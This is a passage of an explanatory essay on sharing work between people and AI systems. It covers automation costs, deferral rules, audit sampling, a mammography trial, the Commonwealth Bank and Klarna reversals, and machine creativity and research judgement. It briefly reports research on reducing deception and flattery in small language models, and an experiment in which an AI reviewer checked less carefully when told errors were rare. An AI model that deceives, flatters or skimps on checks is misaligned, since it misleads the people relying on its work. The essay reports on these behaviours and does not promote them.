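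### The time it takes to check

The model probably overestimates how much time an imperfect system saves. It assumes that people start from the machine's partial result, so if the machine has narrowed eight categories down to two, a person needs only the time to choose between two. But reaction times measured in a laboratory leave out the time it takes to open and read a document, and an official who has to do that may need almost as long with the machine's suggestion as without it.

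In the example, staff working with the 94% system spend 11% of the time they used to spend sorting, which costs 30,000 euros. If checking the machine's answers took more than half as long as sorting from scratch, checking would cost over 140,000 euros, and full automation would be cheaper. The agency could avoid most of the checking through deferral, provided the machine's confidence scores are reliable.

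The model also assumes that people bring the work up to the required standard. But reviewers often accept wrong advice, so partial automation may produce lower quality than the all-human process it replaces. A fair comparison would add the cost of the extra mistakes to the cost of partial automation. However, the model leaves out the benefit of a system that is more accurate than people, which could make full automation worth buying even at a higher price.

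### Two companies that changed their minds

Customer service shows how these calculations can go wrong in practice, because companies there have replaced staff with language-based systems and then reconsidered.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot (Information Age). It reversed the decision in August. The bank had said the bot was reducing calls by 2,000 a week, but calls were rising, and managers were using overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. The staff's union had taken the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal (ITPro). The bank apologised and admitted that it "should have been more thorough" in assessing which roles it needed (HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*).

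Both statements about the calls could be true, because a bot can take 2,000 calls a week while demand grows by more than that. The bank's mistake was to assume that the bot's work would reduce its staff's work by the same amount, without checking how much was left.

The reversal did not last as a general policy. By May 2026 the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten customer conversations without staff, and the bank had reportedly cut hundreds of chat jobs at an outside contractor in Johannesburg, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. If that rate applied to all of the more than two million conversations the bank's systems handle each month, people would still have to handle at least 200,000 of them. That would be partial automation on a large scale. The rate by itself is weak evidence of quality, because a customer who gives up also ends a conversation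 without staff.

In May the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, wrote that "some work will be done by smaller teams" (The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*). By late September the union had counted more than 1,000 job cuts at the bank in 2026 (Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts*, 2026). The bank said more than 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles there. Many of these jobs were in technology, so the total doesn't measure how much customer service the bank has automated.

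Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, said in early 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much focus on cost had lowered the quality of service, and that Klarna would invest in human support. The new scheme began as a pilot with two agents, and Klarna still expected its total staff to shrink that year, according to Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian report on the Bloomberg interview. Headlines nonetheless presented the change as a return to hiring people.

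By November 2025, Siemiatkowski said Klarna's chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved 60 million dollars (CX Dive, 2025). Klarna's total staff fell from about 7,000 in 2022 to 3,000 in early 2026, and Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030 (Entrepreneur, *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*). IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reported in July 2026 that Klarna has since resumed recruiting people for complex cases, which the chatbot had struggled to handle.

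In the model's terms, Klarna had stopped short of the required accuracy without paying people to do the rest. That looks cheap at first because the wage bill falls immediately, while the cost of poor service appears later, if customers leave. Klarna's reported savings are also its own estimate, and they don't show what the decline in quality cost. Siemiatkowski gave another reason for keeping staff that would still apply if the chatbot improved: customers should always know they can talk to a person if they want to.

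Neither company went back to having people do most of the work. Both cases fit the prediction that people will keep the difficult part of the work, but they also fit a slower move towards full automation, and a few years of announcements aren't enough to show which is happening. Both also made the news because something went wrong. Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea shops, attracted less attention with a chatbot that handles about 47% of customer enquiries. According to IBTimes UK, it kept its roughly 8,500 staff and retrained many of them as interior design advisers.

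The formula also leaves out the cost of reversing a staffing decision. An employer that waits to cut jobs until the work left for people has measurably fallen will pay some wages it could have saved. But if it cuts jobs first, it may have to pay for overtime, recruitment and training, and some of the experienced staff it needs for the hardest cases may not come back.

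## Which cases should be sent to a person?

An organisation can let a machine decide some cases and pass the rest to its staff, which is called deferral. This works only if the staff get the cases where they would outperform the machine by enough to justify their pay.

### The reject option

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer, an idea now known as the reject option. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs *c*. The system should decline whenever its expected loss from answering is at least *c*. If there are two possible answers, and *p* is the probability that the answer is yes, it should

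- answer yes if *p* is above 1 − *c*,
- answer no if *p* is below *c*,
- decline otherwise.

If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the system answers only when it is more than 80% sure. If the penalty is more than 0.5, it should always answer, because even a blind guess has an average penalty of only 0.5. The probability needn't be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that 88% and 96% lead to the same decision when the threshold is 80%, since both are above it. But Chow assumed that the designer knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that later work found the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off.

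### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining a case, so it doesn't account for how well the person who receives the case will handle it. Research on "learning to defer" factors in that person's mistakes. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces this research to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018.

For a given case, let *m* be the machine's chance of error, *h* the person's chance of error, *L* the cost of a mistake and *w* the cost of the person's work. Leaving the case to the machine costs *m* × *L* on average, and sending it to a person costs *w* + *h* × *L*. Referral is therefore cheaper if

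*m* × *L* > *w* + *h* × *L*, which is the same as *m* > *h* + *w* ÷ *L*.

Suppose a fresh decision by an official at the hypothetical benefits agency costs 12 euros and is wrong 4% of the time. A mistake costs 1,000 euros, so the agency should refer a claim if the machine's chance of error is above 5.2% (4% + 12 ÷ 1,000).

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved a version of this rule that leaves out the cost of the expert's work, and showed how to train a system to follow it. Their system has one output for each possible answer and another for "defer". Training rewards it for favouring the right answer to a past case, and for favouring "defer" on a case the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, it will defer exactly when the expert is at least as likely as the system to be right.

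A simpler method is to train the machine alone, then compare its estimated chance of error with the expert's. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the machine's model is too simple to learn every kind of case, because it will compromise between them and may handle none of them well. If the designers train it together with the deferral rule, it can leave one kind to the expert and learn the others properly. However, such a machine is a poor substitute when the expert is away.

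An expert can outperform even the best possible model of the recorded data by knowing something that isn't in the data, such as Professor Glotz's broken leg. The deferral rule has no record of the broken leg either, so it can only pick out the kinds of case in which experts have tended to have information the machine lacked.

### What selective referral saves

Suppose the agency's machine makes most of its 500 errors on 1,000 unusual claims, each with a 32% risk of error. The other 9,000 claims each have a 2% risk.

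| Who decides | Wrong decisions | Cost of mistakes | Cost of officials' work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine decides every claim | 500 | €500,000 | €0 | €500,000 |
| Officials decide every claim | 400 | €400,000 | €120,000 | €520,000 |
| Officials decide the 1,000 unusual claims | 220 | €220,000 | €12,000 | €232,000 |

Selective referral costs less than half as much as either alternative and produces the fewest mistakes. It has these advantages because the risk differs between claims. If all 10,000 claims carried a 5% risk, the machine's average accuracy would be the same, but no claim would reach the threshold for referral.

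*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in AI agents that answer audit questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Across 750 cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of the cases, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Presumably, Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

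Cases that are hard for the machine may also be hard for people, so the agency should calculate costs using officials' error rate on referred claims rather than their average across all claims. If officials got 20% of the unusual claims wrong instead of 4%, the total cost would rise to 392,000 euros, still less than using the machine alone. Referring these claims saves money unless officials get more than 30.8% of them wrong.

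Officials' accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a system that tracks an expert's recent record and adjusts its referrals as the expert tires. It beat standard deferral on tasks including chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts' accuracy in these tests depended only on time, whereas real fatigue may affect hard cases more. Staff can also handle only a limited number of cases, so *To Defer or Not to Defer?* lets the cost of a referral depend on how busy they are. If the agency's officials had time for only 500 claims, they should get the 500 riskiest, even though the risk of some other claims also exceeds 5.2%.

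### When the machine's confidence is wrong

All of this depends on how accurately the machine estimates its own risk. Suppose it estimates a 4% risk for the 1,000 unusual claims instead of 32%. None of them reaches the threshold, so the agency refers none and pays 500,000 euros, the same as it would with no officials. If the machine makes this mistake with only half of the unusual claims, the agency pays 366,000 euros. Too little confidence also raises the cost. If the machine estimates a 6% risk for the 9,000 ordinary claims, every claim goes to officials and the agency pays 520,000 euros.

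Overconfidence is harder to discover than underconfidence, because no official sees the claims that should have been sent to a person but weren't. Deferral is therefore a weak defence against failures the designers did not foresee. A fixed rule such as Robodebt's income averaging doesn't produce a probability, so a threshold can't be used to choose which cases to send to a person.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found that language models often state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. All eight models they tested were overconfident on questions that combine text and pictures. The gap between average confidence and accuracy was about 10 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and almost 60 for the worst model. Answers given with more confidence were still generally more accurate, so stated confidence is useful for sorting cases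 even when it is too high.

An organisation can correct for this by grouping cases into bands of stated confidence and rechecking a random sample from each. In simulated audits of 200 answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Choi and colleagues estimated its overall accuracy with a typical error of 2.5 percentage points when they sampled each band in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when they took equal numbers from each band. The benefits agency could then compare each band's measured error rate with 5.2%. If claims with a stated risk of 4% were wrong a third of the time, it would start referring them.

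Good calibration is not enough either. If the average risk is 5%, a machine that reports a 5% risk for every claim is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone choose which claims to refer.

### A field test in breast cancer screening

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. A pooled analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, so finding one additional cancer takes about 2,300 second readings. Radiologists could skip many of these if software can identify the women who most need a second reader.

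The Swedish MASAI trial tested this on 105,934 women who attended screening between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to the usual two readers. For the other half, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The program also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or higher, and the radiologists were told to look at the image before turning the marks on.

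*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round.

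| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Healthy women recalled for tests | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Only 7.2% of examinations in the AI group had a score of 10.

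The interval cancers were the trial's main test because they show whether dropping the second reader lets cancers through. The difference of 82 to 93 could easily be chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents it as "fewer missed cancer cases". The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers, so the new method narrowly passed. The evidence that it finds a larger share of cancers is stronger, but some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. Each group had three low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, a type that is a particular concern for overdiagnosis.

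In MASAI, the program's risk scores determined which examinations got a second human reader, but at least one radiologist read every examination. The trial therefore supports using risk scores to allocate people's time, but it doesn't show that the program could handle low-risk cases without a radiologist. It also can't show how much of the benefit came from the risk scores and how much from the marks, because the radiologists in the AI group had both.

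The radiologists also often disagreed with the program. It flagged 655 examinations as extra high risk, and they had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9%. Recalling everyone the program flagged would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 the radiologists recalled. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that the final decision should stay with radiologists. That is plausible, although the published totals don't show how many of those 400 women later turned out to have cancer.

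Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University. Their results may differ from the trial's, because the trial's radiologists all worked at one centre, with one make of X-ray machine and one version of the program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study, found that a newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, compared with 87.1% for the version in MASAI. The share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. A clinic that updates the program should therefore recheck the threshold score for sending a scan to a second reader.

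### Why a careful person might skip the check

Referring the right cases achieves little if the person then approves the machine's suggestion without looking. Automation bias is one explanation, but Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show that a worker with no such bias may do the same. In their model, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the system and not check. The worker checks only if

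(chance the AI is wrong) × (chance the check finds the error) × (value to the worker of correcting it) > (effort of checking).

The employer would make the same calculation, but it usually has more at stake. Suppose one of the agency's officials would catch 40% of the machine's errors. If 5% of files contain errors, checking catches an error in 2% of files, which is worth 20 euros per file to the agency, ignoring false overrides. If a missed error brings the official only some criticism, equivalent to losing 50 euros, the check is worth 1 euro to them. An official who values ten minutes of their time at more than 1 euro will skip the check, and a course on automation bias won't change that.

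Selective referral improves these incentives. The machine's recommendations are wrong for 32% of the unusual claims, so the same check is worth 6.40 euros to the official.

In the model, small differences between workers can produce completely different behaviour, because the worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of tasks they hand over. Their best choice is therefore to hand over everything or nothing, which means a better AI system can make the employer worse off. In Huang and colleagues' main example, a success is worth 14 points more than a failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer, who also bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Suppose a worker is right 75% of the time, spends 1 point of effort per task and is bad at checking the AI's work. If the AI is right 65% of the time, handing over a task saves the worker 1 point of effort but loses an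 average of 1.4 through extra failures, so the worker does every task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, the loss falls to 0.7 points and the worker hands over everything unchecked. The employer then loses 1.3 points per task and saves only 0.3 in effort. The employer stops losing out once the AI is about as accurate as the worker.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician agreed with experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases without AI and in 15 cases with it, but took about a third less time with it. The AI alone agreed with experts on all the findings in 14 cases. These results are consistent with a worker accepting slightly worse results to save effort, but the two-case difference could be due to chance, and the researchers do not present the data as a test of the model.

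An employer can respond by rewarding either correct results or the checking itself. In the model, a fixed reward for results helps with only some workers, while a reward for checking makes more of them check. But checking is hard to observe. A computer log can show that an official opened a payslip but not that they compared it with the claim, so testing whether officials catch planted errors is probably a better measure.

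People also check less if they think the machine is better than it is. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this with AI models as the reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs written by a smaller model, and Lijo had planted a wrong figure in some of them. Claude could look up each of a brief's nine figures at a stated cost. When told truthfully that 30% of the briefs had an error, it let no errors through. When told 3%, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding a warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. As Lijo says, this shows nothing directly about people, but it matters to organisations that use one model to check another.

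### Where to spend a fixed budget for audits

To find out whether referral and review pay, an organisation has to recheck some cases carefully enough to establish the right answer. Checking equal numbers of every kind of case wastes effort if some kinds are more predictable than others. The statistician Jerzy Neyman's rule from 1934 sets the number of checks for each kind in proportion to

√(*v* × *A* ÷ *c*),

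where *v* is how much an accurate estimate for that kind matters, *A* is how much the results vary and *c* is the cost of a check.

Suppose the agency can afford 1,000 audits to estimate its machine's overall error rate, and every audit costs the same. Here, *v* is the square of a group's share of the claims, and *A* is the group's error rate times one minus that rate, which gives 0.22 for the unusual claims and 0.02 for the ordinary ones. The rule assigns 270 audits to the unusual claims and 730 to the ordinary ones. If the agency instead audited in proportion to the number of claims, with 10% of audits going to the unusual ones, it would need about 1,320 audits for an equally precise estimate.

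But the agency doesn't know the error rates before it starts. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) proposes learning them along the way. Its method applies to estimates that combine AI predictions with people's answers, and *A* is the variation in those answers that the predictions don't explain. Each new answer improves the estimate and the measure of how hard that task is. The method then spends the next part of the budget where the expected improvement for the money is largest, with some allowance for tasks it has seldom tried.

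In a simulation, this method needed up to 22.7% fewer human answers than an equal split to reach the same accuracy. In a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, the reduction was at most 4.5%. For an agency whose cases differ little in difficulty, importance and cost, an equal split is therefore nearly as good and much easier to explain. The gains were larger, with up to 40% less error, in scenarios that Ye and colleagues constructed so that all three varied together.

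### How many clean audits before review can stop?

An organisation that wants to stop reviewing some kind of case needs evidence that the machine's error rate is low enough. If the true rate is *q*, the chance that *n* independent audits all find no error is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *q* or more with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *q*), or about 3 ÷ *q*.

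Lijo applies this to the error rate below which checking stops being worthwhile. If finding an error takes five minutes on average and missing one wastes ten hours, that rate is about 0.85%, and it takes 352 clean audits in a row to justify stopping. In the experiment with AI reviewers, checking was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%, so 67 clean audits would have been enough. The smaller model produced 140 briefs with no errors of its own, so at those stakes nobody needed to review them.

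The benefits agency can leave a claim to the machine if the machine's error rate is below 5.2%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 57 audits without an error, which is too strict a test for the ordinary claims. If the machine's true error rate on these claims is 2%, the agency would be right to leave them to it, but the machine would have only a 32% chance of passing. A larger sample can allow for a few errors. Four errors in 200 audits would put the rate below about 4.5% with 95% confidence.

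The auditors also have to be more accurate than ordinary officials. If they wrongly reject 4% of correct decisions, a flawless machine will seem to have a 4% error rate. The result holds only for the same program and the same kinds of claim, so the agency should keep auditing a small random sample after it stops the reviews, and restart the count after a major update.

Audits are much less useful against rare disasters. Suppose a fault would cost 200,000 euros per case and an official would always notice it. At 12 euros per claim, an official's decision is worth paying for if the fault affects more than 0.006% of claims. To show that the fault is rarer than that, the agency would need about 50,000 audits without finding it, five times the number of claims it has to decide.

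## Should people do the creative work and machines the administration?

Deferral divides work between people and machines case by case. An older proposal is to divide it by type, with people doing the creative part of every job and machines doing the administration.

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, based his version on a record of his own working hours in 1957. He spent about 85% of what he regarded as thinking time getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. He once wanted to compare six sets of results on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way. He took several hours to convert the figures, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He also noticed that he often chose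 what to attempt by how much clerical work it would take.

Licklider proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers do the routine work in between. The possible gain is easy to calculate. If a share *s* of a job is clerical, and people still spend a fraction *u* of the old clerical time on instructing and checking the machine, the same work takes

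(1 − *s*) + *s* × *u*

of the time it took before. On Licklider's figures, a machine that needed no attention would cut the time to 15%, so he could do 6.7 times as much. If instructing and checking took 30% of the old clerical time, he could do 2.5 times as much. In a job that is only 20% clerical, even a perfect machine allows just 1.25 times as much.

Licklider knew that one man's record was thin evidence, and he hoped it wasn't typical. One of his main aims was for computers to help people work out what the problem was, so he didn't want a strict separation between creative work and administration. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the idea of AI as a colleague back to him. He expected machines to outdo people at most kinds of thinking eventually, and guessed that the partnership might last anywhere from 10 to 500 years.

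People who say that humans should do the creative work may mean that machines cannot create, that people create better, or that people should keep creative work because they value it. A single machine discovery could refute the first claim. Whether the second is true may change with every new model, and the third could hold even if machines were better at everything. People who make any of these claims usually also promise that automating the paperwork will free time for something better.

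### How much time does it free?

Doctors have a lot of paperwork that machines could help with. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* cites a survey of nearly 1,400 emergency physicians in which 31% said they spent more than six hours a week writing up notes after hours. An AI scribe listens to the consultation and drafts the note for the doctor to correct.

*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that in simulated primary care consultations, documentation took up 36.3% of the consultation without an AI scribe and 11.2% with one. If everything else had taken the same time, consultations with a scribe would have been 28% shorter. The actual average reduction was small enough to be due to chance, and clinicians had to spend some time reviewing and editing the scribe's notes.

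Studies of AI scribes in real clinics show a clearer effect on how doctors feel than on how long they work. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, found 13 studies of these scribes, including two randomised trials, with two products dominating the research. One trial assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual routine, and both scribes significantly reduced the workload that physicians reported. Across the studies that measured documentation time, the average saving was 0.24 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from a saving of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61.

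The more striking figures come from weaker study designs. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* covered 263 clinicians in six health systems. After 30 days with a scribe, the share of outpatient clinicians reporting burnout had fallen from 51.9% to 38.8%. They also reported less after-hours documentation and more attention for their patients, which is close to what the promise describes. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the scribe's effect from the novelty of a new tool. Earlier studies cited in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found the largest savings among doctors who used a scribe for most of their notes, but those may be the doctors it suited best.

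Two British government evaluations of AI in office work reached different results. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports on a trial in late 2024, in which about 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own pilot from the same months and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. In a small set of observed tasks, Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than other staff, but they made worse slides, though faster, and analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. Both evaluations can be right, because people can save time on the tasks for which they choose to use Copilot without the department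 producing more. They may also forget the time they spent correcting its mistakes.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to payroll records, which track hours and pay without relying on memory. Users of AI chatbots estimated that they saved about 3% of their working time, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week, and most said they had put that time into other work. Their earnings and recorded hours had not changed detectably, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The data end in 2024, and today's models can take over far more of a job. They also can't show whether the other work was more interesting.

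The employer decides how staff use the time saved. If each official at the hypothetical benefits agency saved 26 minutes a day, the agency could have them phone a claimant whose papers conflict, or it could raise their daily quota from 50 files to 53. Only the phone call would give them more of the work that people are supposed to be better at.

### Can machines create?

Computer programs made scientific discoveries long before chatbots existed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes BACON, a 1980s program that rediscovered forms of well-known scientific laws by looking for constant ratios and products in tables of measurements. Adam, a robot that King helped to develop, formed competing hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and carried out experiments to decide between them, and revised its estimates. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge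 in this way.

BACON showed that a step that looks creative when a person takes it can consist of simple operations, so calling machine discovery "only search" doesn't show that it isn't creative. Machines do create if creating means producing something new and valuable. A definition that requires an experience or intention that machines lack would exclude them whatever they discovered, but it wouldn't help a manager decide who should do which job.

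The clearest recent example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, confirmed the result.

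So a machine did much of the creative work on one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The person contributed direction, mostly at the start. A machine also did the checking, which one might call the administrative part. The case doesn't show how far Claude would have got without Alpöge. People had also chosen the problem more than 160 years earlier, and everyone agreed on what would count as solving it.

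### Who has the better ideas?

Early experiments with language models mostly tested whether AI helps people create, which is augmentation. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some could first get up to five ideas from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Readers rated the stories of people who were offered five ideas about 8% more novel and 9% more useful (for example, more suitable for publication) than those of people without AI. The least creative writers gained most. However, stories written with AI ideas resembled each other more, so a publisher who wants variety may end up worse off even though each writer benefits.

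*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a field experiment with 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The employees spent a day in mid-2024 developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool that ran on GPT-4. Experts rated the proposals without knowing how each had been produced.

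| | Quality compared with one person without AI | Share rated in the top tenth | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | – | 5.8% | 381 |
| Two people without AI | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% | 412 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% | 886 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% | 925 |

One person with AI did at least as well on average as two people without it. With AI, adding a second person barely changed the average but may have made an outstanding proposal more likely. The difference between 7.7% and 15.0% narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, so some of their higher ratings may reflect extra detail rather than better ideas. Nobody rated proposals by AI alone, so the experiment can't show synergy.

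AI also made specialists' ideas more alike. Among people working alone without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. This difference disappeared among those who used AI. The researchers who ran the study count that as a benefit because the proposals became more balanced, but it may be the same effect that Doshi and Hauser warned about. Balance helps a firm that wants one sound proposal, but may not help one that collects many proposals in the hope that one will be surprising.

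Participants first wrote down five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for people who had AI (choosing at random would give 20%). People with AI still ended up with better ideas, because all five of theirs were better. The researchers suggest that the tool may have flattered people's first ideas, or that people understand an idea less well when they haven't worked it out themselves. The result suggests that coming up with ideas and choosing between them are different skills, and that help with one can harm the other. However, this was not one of the experiment's two main questions, and the result doesn't show how well an AI would have chosen.

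### Choosing what to work on

AI agents are now good at solving problems that someone else has set. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents had reduced ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

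Machines can also be good at designing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model decided which experiments to run and drew the conclusions, while a separate program wrote the code so that coding skill would not affect the result. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times the expert's efficiency, and some tasks had only two experts for comparison.

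Political scientists found that AI models have a similar strength in designing research but are weaker at choosing questions. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field, without knowing which were which. GPT-4's research designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but those of almost all the leading models released in 2026 came out ahead. The models' questions did worse, and graders thought they would learn more from the answers to Snyder's. But the human graders didn't agree consistently about which questions were good. If experts have no common standard, a model can hardly learn to meet it, and it's unclear what people's advantage consists of.

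In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) looked for cases where experts do agree. They had Claude write proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion for judgements they were strongly confident about, and to 77% once Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. On the remaining 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time.

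Even that 60% may be partly luck. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would score that well about 4% of the time, and if ten people did so, there would be a one in three chance that at least one of them would score that well. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two scored near chance and one below it. Improving at research tasks in general has apparently not made models better at this one.

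The test measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong about which proposals would succeed. It also leaves out most of the hard choices, because researchers disagree on those. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model also had little chance to think and couldn't search the web.

Other evidence points the same way. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based at Princeton gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed directions that impressed these reviewers, but quickly dropped them after testing them on poor or made-up data. This is suggestive at best, because there were only two cases, and the reviewers knew that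 an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but not the specific approaches. However, this kind of test penalises originality, since a brilliant idea that nobody else had would count as a miss.

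Models may lack this kind of judgement mainly because few people have trained them in it. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a fairly small model trained on scientists' preferences between research ideas. It predicted these preferences about 14 percentage points better than the best ready-made models, which were close to chance. It also matched scientists' preferences more often than conference reviewers agree with each other, although the two figures come from different sets of proposals. Predicting which ideas scientists will like is still easier than knowing which will turn out to matter, because that may take years to discover.

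Together, these results suggest a different dividing line. Machines do well at creative work when there is a clear test of success, such as a proof checker, a score or an accepted design standard, but they do worse when somebody has to decide what is worth doing. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes dividing AI safety research this way, with machines taking the tasks that have a measurable result and people deciding which results to measure and why. King similarly thinks that people are still better at telling important questions from ones that are merely easy to answer. Licklider also left goals and criteria to people, but he included forming hypotheses, which is no longer clearly a human task.

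### Work that people want to keep

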